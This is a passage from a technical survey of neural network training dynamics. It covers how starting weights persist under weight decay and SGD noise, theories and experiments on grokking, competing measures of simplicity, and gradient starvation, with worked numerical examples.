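The third sum follows from a short calculation in the two-weight network. A plain gradient step changes a² and b² by equal amounts, apart from terms of order η². Adam multiplies the two gradients by different factors, p and q, so the imbalance changes by about −2ηg·ab(p − q), where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. This expression gives the size of the change but not its sign, so Adam can move the imbalance without reducing it. Gronich and Vardi's theorem on narrow linear networks covers a case where Adam's solution still depends on the initial weights.

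The evidence is clearest for weight decay. Das and colleagues trained the nine-layer network with SGD at several learning rates and strengths of decay, using five starting scales. At batch size 128, 300 epochs amount to 93,750 steps, which gives these values if one ignores the cosine schedule:

| Learning rate | λ | λ Σηₖ | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 points |
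| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 points |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 points |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 points |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 points |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.4 | 0.9 points |

The two settings with a sum of 0.94 had nearly the same spread, even though their learning rates differed by a factor of ten. The memory almost vanished between 0.94 and 4.7. Weight decay alone would shrink the starting weights to 39 percent of their size at 0.94 and to 1 percent at 4.7. The cosine schedule roughly halves all the sums, so the true threshold is lower, but the comparison between settings still holds. Shrinking the weights of a BatchNorm network has little direct effect on its function, but it makes later steps change the weights' direction more, which helps the network move away from its random features.

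The threshold is not universal. At batch size 16, two settings with the same sum, 7.5, left spreads of 2.8 and 0.4 points. The setting with the smaller spread had a ten times higher learning rate and so a hundred times more accumulated SGD noise, which probably explains the difference. Most runs in this sweep used a single random seed, so differences of a point or less mean little.

For SGD without weight decay, the spread fell as (1/b) Σηₖ² rose. This quantity is the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. In the main experiment, at batch size 128, it was 0.0007 and the spread was 26.5 points. Even after 5,000 epochs, it was only 0.012. At batch size 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reached 4.7 and the spread fell to 9.7 points. At batch size 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, it reached 7.3 and the spread fell to 8.1 points.

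Das and colleagues also estimated, at every epoch, how steeply validation accuracy depended on the starting scale. The curves for different batch sizes lay apart when plotted against epochs but roughly coincided when plotted against the sums, for both SGD and Adam. The estimates are noisy, and the formulas come from linear and other simplified models, so this agreement supports the general pattern better than the exact formulas.

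The sum for SGD, (1/b) Σηₖ², omits the loss, which matters for premise 2. In the two-weight network, each step erodes the imbalance by an amount proportional to η²L, but the sum keeps growing at the same rate even when the loss is practically zero. It is therefore closer to an upper limit on the accumulated noise than to a measure of it. In the long runs at batch size 16, going from 300 to 5,000 epochs raised the sum from about 0.05 to 0.8, but the spread fell only from 22.8 to 21.9 points. Either 0.8 was still too little, or the noise had mostly disappeared as the loss fell. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because Das and colleagues did not vary the course of the loss while holding the sum fixed.

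### What a fast fit cuts short

Premise 4 can hold when a network simplifies mainly because of SGD's own noise. With weight decay or fresh label noise, a fast fit prevents simplification only if training stops too soon afterwards.

In the tuned recipe, almost all the weight decay acted before the fit. By the same rough count as in the table, λ Σηₖ was 3.1 over the whole run. Momentum makes each step about ten times as effective, which raises this to about 31, far above the values at which the memory disappeared in the other runs. The network did not fit 99.5 percent of the training images until about epoch 166 of 200, when the cosine schedule had already applied about 99 percent of its total learning rate. The high learning rate and weight decay before the fit erased the starting scale, rather than the late fit itself.

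## Grokking: generalization long after the training data are fitted

Grokking occurs when a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, where they trained small networks on part of a modular arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. A network soon got every training example right, while its answers for the other entries stayed near chance. After much more training, its accuracy on those entries suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) trace the behaviour back to a 2020 experiment by Blanc and colleagues, which showed the same delay in matrix recovery with label noise.

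Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced the effect in a simple setting. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to add modulo 97, using 40 percent of the 9,409 possible pairs. They used full-batch gradient descent, which ruled out mini-batch noise as a cause. With a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, training accuracy reached 100 percent within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100 percent at around ten million steps. At these settings, weight decay alone takes five million steps to shrink a weight to 37 percent of its size, so the jump came on the timescale of weight decay.

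Grokking supports premise 1, since the network fits its training data quickly and improves slowly afterward. But it also looks like a counterexample to the whole argument, because the network still learns the general rule eventually.

### Large starting weights and small weight decay

Lyu and colleagues explain the delay with a theorem about networks whose output scales as a power of the weights. The weights start at α times a fixed vector, with large α and zero starting output. At this scale training is lazy, meaning that the network fits the data with a tiny relative change in its weights. Weight decay then shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Their direction hardly changes, and the network keeps computing the lazy solution. This differs from ordinary lazy training, where the weights also stay nearly the same size.

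The lazy regime ends when αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, at

t ≈ (ln α)/λ.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, for very large α, the network still computes the lazy solution at any fixed fraction (less than 1) of this time. Slightly after this time, its weights come close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the norm (with a squared loss) or maximizing the margin (in classification).

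We can follow the move in the three-feature diagonal network, whose sparse fit uses only the middle feature. Under gradient flow, fitting leaves the product of a coefficient's two weights unchanged, but weight decay shrinks it as e^(−2λt). Once the network has fitted the data, its coefficients are therefore those that gradient flow would reach from a starting scale of αe^(−λt), apart from misses of order λ. From α = 10, this gives:

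| Time t | Effective starting scale | Coefficients | Squared norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after the fit | 10 | (0.35, 0.50, 0.35) | 600 |
| 2.3/λ | 1 | (0.35, 0.50, 0.35) | 6.1 |
| 4.6/λ | 0.1 | (0.20, 0.71, 0.20) | 1.1 |
| 6.9/λ | 0.01 | (0.06, 0.91, 0.06) | 1.0 |

When α = 10, the squared norm falls by 99 percent before the function changes noticeably. Most of the change in the function then takes place between times 2.3/λ and 6.9/λ. This transition lasts equally long for any large α, but the wait before it grows as ln α. The wait is half as long as the transition when α = 10 and three times as long when α = 10⁶, so the transition is sharp only relative to the wait.

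The experiments agree with the formula on the direction of both effects. Raising the starting scale of the modular-addition network from 1 to 100 delayed the jump, as did lowering the weight decay. Too much weight decay interfered with the fit and eventually made the training accuracy collapse.

In another test, a model had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5 percent of its entries. The lazy solution puts a zero in every unseen entry. Gradient descent fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the error on the unseen entries dropped only after about a million steps.

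The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues first trained a diagonal network on 256 examples with 100,000 features, only three of which mattered. The early, lazy solution failed on new data, while the later, sparse one reached 100 percent test accuracy. They then generated data that a classifier using many features separates with a wide margin. This time, test accuracy reached 100 percent early and later fell to nearly 50 percent, so stopping soon after the fit would have given a better model. They called this misgrokking.

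The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and the first-order conditions do not guarantee that the network has found the smallest norm or the widest margin. Xu and colleagues therefore point out that the theorem alone does not prove grokking. For matrix completion, Lyu and colleagues proved that gradient flow eventually comes close to the true matrix, but they did not bound how long this takes.

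### A proof for ridge regression

Xu and colleagues proved the whole sequence for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model has m coefficients and is trained on n examples, where m is larger than n, and some setting of the coefficients gives the right answer for every input. Training starts from random coefficients with variance ν². As in the earlier null-space example, fitting the data changes only part of this starting point. Weight decay alone acts on the rest, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step.

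Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the loss on new data is at most ε. For Gaussian features with variance 1/m and true coefficients of norm 1, the bounds are

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ημ) and t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ),

where μ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of XᵀX, and X is again the table of training inputs. They hold with high probability when there are enough examples and features and λ is small.

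One of their standard settings was n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, with μ about 0.47 by a standard estimate for large random matrices. With these values, the model fits the data within about 1,500 steps but cannot generalize before about step 12,000. Reducing λ to 0.00001 leaves the fitting time unchanged but moves the earliest generalization to about step 120,000. In their simulations, both times followed the bounds closely as the settings changed. A larger starting scale raises both times, but only logarithmically.

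The speed of fitting enters the bounds through μ, which appears in the bound on t₁ but not the one on t₂. If the model fits faster, the gap between fitting and generalizing grows, but the model need not generalize any later. A longer grokking delay is therefore not in itself evidence that fitting quickly did harm.

This model has fixed features, so grokking does not require a network to learn new ones. It does not require a sudden change either, because the loss on new data declines smoothly. Accuracy plateaus and then jumps if predictions count as correct only when their error is below a threshold. Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a ReLU network to output zero everywhere. The proof does not cover that case, but the times depended on weight decay, starting scale and the other settings in qualitatively the same way.

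### Why weight decay can favour the general solution

In ridge regression, weight decay only erases a leftover, but in modular arithmetic the network has to replace one way of computing the answers with another. To explain why it does so, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network contains two circuits, or parts that can each produce the right training answers. One memorizes the examples and forms quickly. The other implements the general rule and forms slowly, but it needs a smaller weight norm to reach the same training loss, so they call it more efficient. Under weight decay, the network can lower its total penalty by relying less on the memorizing circuit and more on the general one.

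The three-feature network shows the same trade-off on a small scale. The smallest weights that produce the lazy solution have a squared norm of 1.21, compared with 1.00 for the sparse solution. Varma and colleagues also tested the explanation in reverse. They continued training a network that had already generalized, but on so few examples that memorizing them required smaller weights than generalizing did. The network's accuracy on new data fell again.

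Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the role of the norm into a formula for the delay:

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(‖θ_fit‖²/‖θ_general‖²), with γ about ηλ,

up to a constant factor. The two squared norms are those at the time of the fit and after generalization. The reasoning is that weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially, so the time to get from one value to the other is proportional to the logarithm of their ratio.

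To test it, they trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. They ran ten random seeds for each strength of weight decay:

| λ | Runs that generalized | Mean step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none within 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none within 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
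| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | none |

For λ between 0.1 and 1, stronger weight decay made the network generalize sooner, as the formula predicts. At λ = 1, the squared norm fell from about 2,600 at the time of the fit to about 270. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures at 0.01 and below to weight decay being too weak to cause grokking. But at λ = 0.01 their formula predicts a delay of well over 100,000 steps, so these runs probably ended too soon. The runs at 2 and above failed because weight decay kept the network from ever reaching a high-norm fit.

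Other results fit the law less well. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should multiply the time by roughly ten, but the time rose about 57-fold, from 1,760 to 100,350 steps. When the network learned multiplication instead of addition, the delay was about 3.5 times as long, although the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about a fifth larger. The formula's predictions of the delay were off by 35 percent on average.

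The derivation also assumes that the loss gradient is zero throughout the delay. If weight decay acted alone, though, the network would soon stop fitting the training data, so the gradient must counteract some of the decay. At λ = 1, weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm by 0.2 percent per step, but the fitted rate was 0.14 percent, which suggests that the gradient slowed the shrinkage. The logarithmic law is a reasonable first estimate of the delay in networks where weight decay causes it, but its constant factor depends on the task.

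### Two phases or two speeds

De Mello Koch and Ghosh treat grokking as an extreme case of their two phases, fast curve fitting and slow compression. Their evidence is that grokking, double descent and a decline in the mutual information between the input and the hidden layers happened on similar timescales in two quite different settings. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and falls again during training. The mutual information measures how much a layer's activity reveals about the particular input. They argue that standard training does not directly optimize the slow phase, which may therefore last longer than necessary.

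We would expect matching timescales if the three phenomena had a common cause, but the match does not identify the cause. The claim about optimization fits training without weight decay better. With weight decay, the objective does reward a smaller norm, and the slow phase is slow because λ is small.

Later measurements challenge the idea that the phases follow one another. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split each network into its final layer, called the readout, and the earlier layers, which compute the features. They measured feature quality by projecting the features onto random subspaces and finding the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries could still separate the classes. A smaller number means more robust features. The tasks were modular addition, permutation composition, and sparse parity, in which the label depends on three of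 40 inputs.

The features improved gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20 to 80 percent of their total improvement on training examples, and about 5 to 50 percent on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. During this early period, the updates to the readout suited the training examples much better than the test examples, but this difference disappeared as the network began to generalize. Chou and colleagues conclude that the network learns features and fits the readout at the same time but at different speeds.

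These results are evidence against the strict account that features do not change until grokking begins. They are consistent with premise 1, which only requires simplification to be slower than fitting, and with the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, which describes the limit of very large starting weights.

Chou and colleagues also found that unusual training causes some examples of delayed generalization. In one case from earlier work, a network grokked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after starting with weights more than four times their normal size and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Its features got worse during the delay, and it ended at about 80 percent accuracy. The delay disappeared with normal starting weights and the full training set. Chou and colleagues' example of double descent likewise disappeared without wrong labels in the training data, which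 weakens the case for treating double descent as a sign of a universal compression phase.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, also found that features changed continuously in one-layer transformers learning modular addition. They normalized the signals at different points in the architecture. The network generalized soonest when they normalized the input to the block that processes each token separately. When they normalized only the signals that determine where attention goes, it did not generalize within 10,000 epochs. The speed at which a version fitted the training data did not predict how soon it would generalize, which is evidence against fitting speed as the deciding factor.

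Singh and colleagues also questioned a common way of making networks lazier, which is to multiply the output by a constant. Earlier experiments had divided the learning rate by the square of that constant to keep the size of the updates the same. This correction is right for plain gradient descent with a squared loss, but not for AdamW with cross-entropy. In their own experiments, a larger constant slowed grokking with the correction and sped it up without it. Researchers who scale the output can therefore mistake an effect of step size for an effect of laziness.

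### Grokking without weight decay

Cross-entropy can produce grokking without weight decay, because the weights keep drifting toward a larger margin after the network fits the training data. Lyu and colleagues repeated their modular-addition experiment with weight decay λ = 0 and divided the learning rate by the loss to speed up the drift. Test accuracy rose from near zero to 100 percent as training time t went from about 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At a constant learning rate, no computer could finish such a run, and numerical collapse would usually stop it first.

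Training with a squared loss can also produce grokking in a practical time without weight decay, if the fast fit is incomplete. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model in which each label y is +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, where ε is very small, so the label can always be read from it. The other d inputs are random noise. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each noise input by a single weight. The core feature contributes θy to the output, where θ = εuv. The ideal model has θ = 1 and zero weight on the noise inputs.

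The noise weights respond quickly and can memorize labels. The core grows slowly because the signal is weak and its coefficient is a product of two weights that start small. If u and v start equal and there is no weight decay, gradient flow gives

dθ/dt = 2εhθ,

where h is the average of 1 − yf(x) over the training examples. So θ at time t equals its starting value times e^(2ε∫h dt). The growth of the core depends on the misfit added up over training, much as the effective starting scale of a diagonal network depends on the loss integral.

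Suppose there are 400 examples and 360 noise inputs. The noise weights can remove about 90 percent of the loss, enough to classify almost every training example correctly, while accuracy on new data remains near chance. The remaining 10 percent keeps the core growing. Test accuracy reaches 95 percent when θ rises to about 0.83. According to the formula Gning and Dohmatob derive, this happens at t ≈ 3,100 if ε = 0.01 and θ starts at 0.01. The times observed in their simulations agreed with the formula.

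The squared norm of the weights rises from about 11 to 200 during this process, so a network can grok while its norm increases. In the theory of Truong and colleagues, grokking requires the norm to fall, but the theory assumes that the network can memorize its data exactly, which the noise weights cannot do here.

### When the delay becomes permanent

The same model shows what happens as the fast fit becomes more complete. With 400 examples and a weak enough signal, the time the core takes to grow is inversely proportional to the share of the loss that the noise weights cannot remove:

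| Noise inputs | Share of the loss left after the fast fit | Relative time to learn the core |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 1 |
| 360 | 10% | 5 |
| 395 | 1.25% | 40 |
| 440 | 0 | never |

With close to 400 noise inputs, the model takes even longer to reach high test accuracy than the table suggests, because large noise weights still disturb its predictions after it has learned most of the core.

With 440 noise inputs, the noise weights fit every label exactly and the misfit disappears. If these weights start at zero, the integral of h is only about 10. With ε = 0.01, θ grows from 0.010 to about 0.012 and then stops. Test accuracy stays at chance however long training continues. The argument about timing holds fully here, because the fast part of the model removes the misfit before the slow part has time to learn.

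Adding weight decay does not make the model generalize. Fitting the labels with the core requires weights with a squared norm of at least 2/ε, or 200, whereas fitting them with the noise weights requires only about 10. Weight decay therefore favors memorizing and shrinks the core further. Even with 360 noise inputs, where the model generalizes without weight decay, setting λ = 0.001 kept it from ever reaching 95 percent accuracy.

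An early collapse of the loss therefore delays simplification rather than preventing it if a force that favours the simpler solution remains after the collapse. Weight decay is such a force when the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorized one, and fresh label noise can be another. The collapse prevents simplification when the misfit was the only thing driving it, or when the remaining force favours memorization. Some networks would eventually generalize, but their training ends first. With AdamW at a learning rate of η = 0.001 and weight decay of λ = 0.01, the natural unit of the delay, 1/(ηλ), is 100,000 steps, so a run of 15,000 steps is too short to tell a delay from a permanent failure.

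## What counts as simpler, and whether simplicity comes early or late

In the model with 440 noise inputs, the memorized solution was simpler by weight norm than one that used the core feature, but it was useless on new data. Whether and when training simplifies a network depends on the measure of simplicity.

### Five answers to one missing number

Suppose a network has to complete a table with two rows and two columns. The top row is 1, 2, the bottom row starts with 2, and the last entry is missing. Any number fits the three known entries, and every whole number from 0 to 4 is the simplest choice in some sense:

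| Missing entry | Why it is simple |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fewest nonzero entries and smallest sum of squared entries |
| 1 | Smallest weights in a two-layer linear network that produces the table |
| 2 | Each entry is the larger of its row and column numbers |
| 3 | Each entry is row plus column minus one |
| 4 | Lowest rank, and each entry is row times column |

If the missing entry is 4, the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. In a network, the output of a low-rank weight table depends on only a few combinations of its inputs.

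The 1 comes from minimising the norm of the weights. A two-layer linear network produces the table as the product of two weight matrices. The smallest possible squared norm, meaning the sum of the squared weights, is twice the sum of the table's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent components. Filling the gap with 1 gives singular values of 3 and 1, while filling it with 4 gives 5 and 0. The smallest possible squared norm is therefore 8 with the 1 and 10 with the 4, so minimising the norm gives a different answer here from minimising the rank.

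The answers 2, 3 and 4 each follow a short rule. Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, is the length of the shortest program that prints an object. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but a random string of a million digits needs a program about as long as itself. For such a small table, the choice of programming language can decide which of the three rules is shortest, and therefore which answer is simplest. If the right rule is row plus column minus one, then sparsity, norm and rank all give a wrong answer.

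Exact rank is not very useful for real weight tables, because even slight noise makes every singular value nonzero. Researchers use smooth substitutes. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. The effective rank is e^H, where H is the entropy of the singular values divided by their sum. For the table with a 1 in the gap, the stable rank is 1.11 and the effective rank is 1.75.

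For classifiers, one measure of simplicity is a large margin, which is equivalent to a small norm at a fixed margin and so also depends on which weights are counted. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about margins for two-layer networks whose neurons multiply negative numbers by a factor γ instead of setting them to zero. If the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, gradient flow on the first layer leads to a weight matrix of rank at most 2, with the largest possible margin for its norm. The boundary between the classes is flat, but it need not be the flat boundary with the largest margin. With γ = 0.1 and equal numbers of neurons for each class, the theorem guarantees only 55 percent of that margin.

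The number of weights is a poor measure of simplicity. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the model that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest model that could fit the data.

### Complexity during grokking

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) estimated the description length of small transformers as they learned arithmetic modulo 113. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. The compressed size of the raw weights barely changed during training, because the weights were full of incompressible random detail from initialization and SGD.

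They therefore removed detail before compressing. For each network, they searched over different amounts of rounding and different low-rank approximations of the weight tables. They kept the version that compressed best among those whose training loss differed from the original's by less than a tolerance ε. This made the files 30 to 40 times smaller.

In networks with regularization, complexity rose during memorization and fell as the networks began to generalize. In networks without it, complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalized. The effective rank of the weight matrices also fell in the regularized networks but stayed close to the maximum in the others.

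These results agree with premise 1, since simplification came after the fit and took longer. They also show that, on these tasks, simplification needed a force that kept acting after the fit. Some networks had only weight decay, while others also had noise on the weights and a penalty on effective rank. The penalty makes the fall in rank less surprising in those networks. With a cruder measure that only rounded the weights, DeMoss and colleagues could not detect the rise and fall in complexity in the weight-decay networks on addition and subtraction.

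The measure has a weakness. Ideally, it is the length of the shortest description of any weights with about the same training loss, so two networks with equal losses would have equal complexity, even if one had memorized the data and the other had learned the rule. The measured values differ only because the search is limited to rounded and low-rank versions of the network's own weights. The main experiments also used a tolerance of 1, which is large for a network with a loss near zero, though the pattern was similar at other tolerances.

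An untrained network probably counts as very simple on this measure. It does little better than guessing, so setting all its weights to zero would hardly change its loss. The arbitrary function it computes, which initialization memory preserves, therefore adds almost nothing to its measured complexity. The rise in complexity during memorization reflects how much detail the fit requires, not how far the network has moved from its random start.

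Weight decay does not necessarily shorten the description, because small weights can still store a lot of detail in their later digits. DeMoss and colleagues point out that the information a weight can hold depends on its range divided by its precision. A weight between 0 and 1 with a precision of 0.001 can hold about 10 bits. Halving its range removes one bit, whereas rounding it to the nearest 0.1 removes almost seven.

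The norm nevertheless fell steadily during grokking in a larger set of experiments. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. The time to generalization was roughly proportional to η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64). Doubling the weight decay therefore shortened this time by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2 if it were proportional to 1/(ηλ).

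*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers what it calls a speculative explanation for the rise and fall, similar to Varma and colleagues' account of two competing circuits. Memorizing gets more complex with each additional training example, but the general rule's complexity stays constant. Once the general solution has grown, a cleanup phase removes the memorized part.

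### Simplicity at the start

Other studies reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that networks learn simple functions first and add complexity later. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks with plain SGD and no explicit regularization on binary classification tasks, such as telling the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five.

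One study measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. The measure was the mutual information between the network's answers and the labels, minus the part that remained once the linear classifier's answers were known. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance on the CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier explained 80 percent of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained 31 percent.

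After that point, the network learned patterns that no linear classifier could explain, but it kept the linear part even when it fit every training example. An 18-layer network progressed similarly through functions that convolutional networks of two, four and six layers could learn, although the phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

The linear classifier explains the network's correct answers but not its whole function. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the network's boundary between the classes may be very complicated even in the first phase. So a random leftover from the starting weights could remain throughout without affecting this measure much.

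Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that the preference for simple functions exists before training. They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Almost all are complex, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of description length K.

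The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded which function each network computed. With starting weights of ordinary size, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions grows with complexity at about the rate that the probability of each one falls, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

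They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and stopped as soon as the training error reached zero. For simple targets, the networks with ordinary starting weights predicted the other 64 outputs well. The function these networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. They did not need a long simplification phase after fitting the training data, and making their functions even simpler could have increased the error.

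A network can also remain simple by never fitting the data exactly. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied data in which the target is a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. They proved that, with enough examples and small starting weights, gradient flow ends close to the ordinary least-squares fit, however many neurons the network has. This endpoint is a local minimum of the loss, so further training does not make the network fit the data exactly.

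In the experiments, networks with 10,000 neurons and five inputs interpolated small training sets and predicted poorly. With more than about 3,000 examples, the networks stopped short of interpolation and their test loss was close to the noise level, the lowest possible. The theorem requires a number of examples that grows as d³ ln d, where d is the number of inputs. It also needs restrictive assumptions about the data and the starting weights, but the experiments gave similar results without them.

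In all three accounts, simplicity comes first. If more training then adds complexity, stopping early keeps the network simple. But a fast fall in the loss would not have the same benefit, because the network lowers the remaining loss by adding complexity. In Boursier and Flammarion's case, the loss stays high because the labels are noisy.

### Small and large starts

The size of the starting weights can explain much of the disagreement. Boursier and Flammarion's simple solution depends on early alignment, in which neurons turn toward a few directions while their weights are still small. A neuron contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the output, where w is its list of incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. Early in training, w moves in a direction D set by the data, at a speed proportional to a.

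Suppose a and the length of w both start at s, and w is at right angles to D. While D stays fixed, a and the part of w along D grow exponentially, but the part at right angles stays at s. By the time the neuron's contribution along D reaches 1, about the size needed to fit the data, the angle between w and D is:

| Starting size s | Remaining angle |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89° |
| 1 | 52° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
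| 0.001 | 0.06° |

A neuron that starts small has to grow so much before the network fits the data that its initial random direction becomes negligible. A neuron that starts large can contribute enough to the fit while hardly turning, which is the lazy regime. Its direction can then simplify only after the network has fitted the data.

Experiments by Frei and colleagues show the same dependence on scale. They trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 and tracked the stable rank of the first layer. With TensorFlow's default starting weights, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller starting weights, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit, so the network became simple early in training and more complex later.

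Mingard and colleagues also found that large starting weights weaken the early preference. When they made the starting weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that random networks almost always computed one of them, and SGD did not correct for this. The trained networks usually computed functions more complex than the target, and they generalized worse on simple targets. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also did worse with larger starting weights.

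These networks used the tanh activation, which flattens out for large inputs. In ReLU networks, the preference hardly changes with the starting scale. If a ReLU network has no constants b, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number only rescales its output, so its yes-or-no answers stay the same. The starting scale must therefore affect ReLU networks mainly through training. Das and colleagues measured this effect in image classifiers.

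The theory that training retains simple functions also limits the scale of the starting weights. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that SGD on a linear model can fit noisy labels and still predict as well as the simple rule. In their data, one useful input matches the label in all but a share p of the examples, and each example also has one of many irrelevant inputs. Most irrelevant inputs in new data never appeared in training, so their weights are still at their starting values. The theorem requires these values to be below 1 − 2p, which is about the weight that the useful input acquires. With 10 percent noise, the limit is 0.8. A larger starting weight can override the useful input's effect on the prediction, and further training on the same data won't change that weight.

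### Rules that are short but hard to learn

Starting scale does not explain everything, because a function with a short description can still be hard for gradient descent to find. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis's notes on a lecture, gives the example of parity. Each of d inputs is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the inputs in some unknown subset. A network with about 4d ReLU neurons can compute the label, and an algorithm that solves linear equations can find the subset from about 2d examples. But the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with d.

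The rule is hard to learn because no simple part of it is useful by itself. If the label is x₁x₂, then x₁ agrees with the label exactly half the time, and so does x₂. No linear function of the inputs correlates with the label, so training has no linear phase like the one Nakkiran and colleagues observed. For a typical subset, the gradient contains almost no information about which inputs matter.

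This helps explain how a network can prefer simple functions at the start and still memorize. It first favors functions that random weights often produce or that gradient descent learns quickly. Such functions predict well on many image tasks but not in modular arithmetic, where the network lowers its loss by memorizing instead. Without regularization, DeMoss and colleagues' networks never got past memorizing, so whatever early preference for simplicity they had did not lead them to the general rule.

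### When the fit is too simple

Fitting the training data quickly can also leave a network with a function that is too simple. This happens when the training data contain a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the training labels easily but may fail on other data. Once the network has used the shortcut to lower the loss, little gradient remains for learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and showed that frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones.

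Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs that always agree with the label in the training data, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. The margin on each example is 3w₁ + w₂. If both weights start at zero and the loss is cross-entropy, w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂, so the strong input always contributes nine times as much to the margin as the weak one. At t = 1,000 the margin is 9.2, and the weak input contributes only 0.92 of it. Without the strong input, the weak one would have contributed 6.9 by then.

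If the strong input has the wrong sign on a new example, the output is −8.3 + 0.9 = −7.4, and the classifier is confidently wrong. Longer training does not help, because the ratio of the two terms stays at nine to one. Weight decay does not help either, because these weights already have the smallest norm for their margin.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, found a similar failure in a two-layer ReLU network with 500 neurons. The training points formed two classes in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and the network relied only on the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was nearly zero, but the boundary ran very close to the training points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout,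 BatchNorm and Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary.

Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem covers networks in the lazy regime with two interacting features, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. It shows that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. To counter this, they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty limits how far the network can raise its outputs with the dominant feature, and it restored the curved boundary in their example. It would not change the nine-to-one ratio in the linear example, where the two inputs always occur together in the same proportion.

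Starvation does no harm if the dominant feature is equally reliable in new data, and ignoring the weaker features may even prevent overfitting. But *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems deserve suspicion, because they probably depend on superficial patterns in the training data. High accuracy on held-out data does not rule this out if those data contain the same patterns. The paper therefore uses a low-capacity network to look for shortcuts.

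Gradient starvation has the same cause as the failure in the noise-input model, but the fast part of the network learns a simple shortcut instead of memorizing. A rapid early fall in loss can therefore leave a network too complex or too simple. Stronger weight decay can undo memorization in some networks, but it may reinforce a shortcut whose weights are already small.

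## Training data: what makes the loss fall fast

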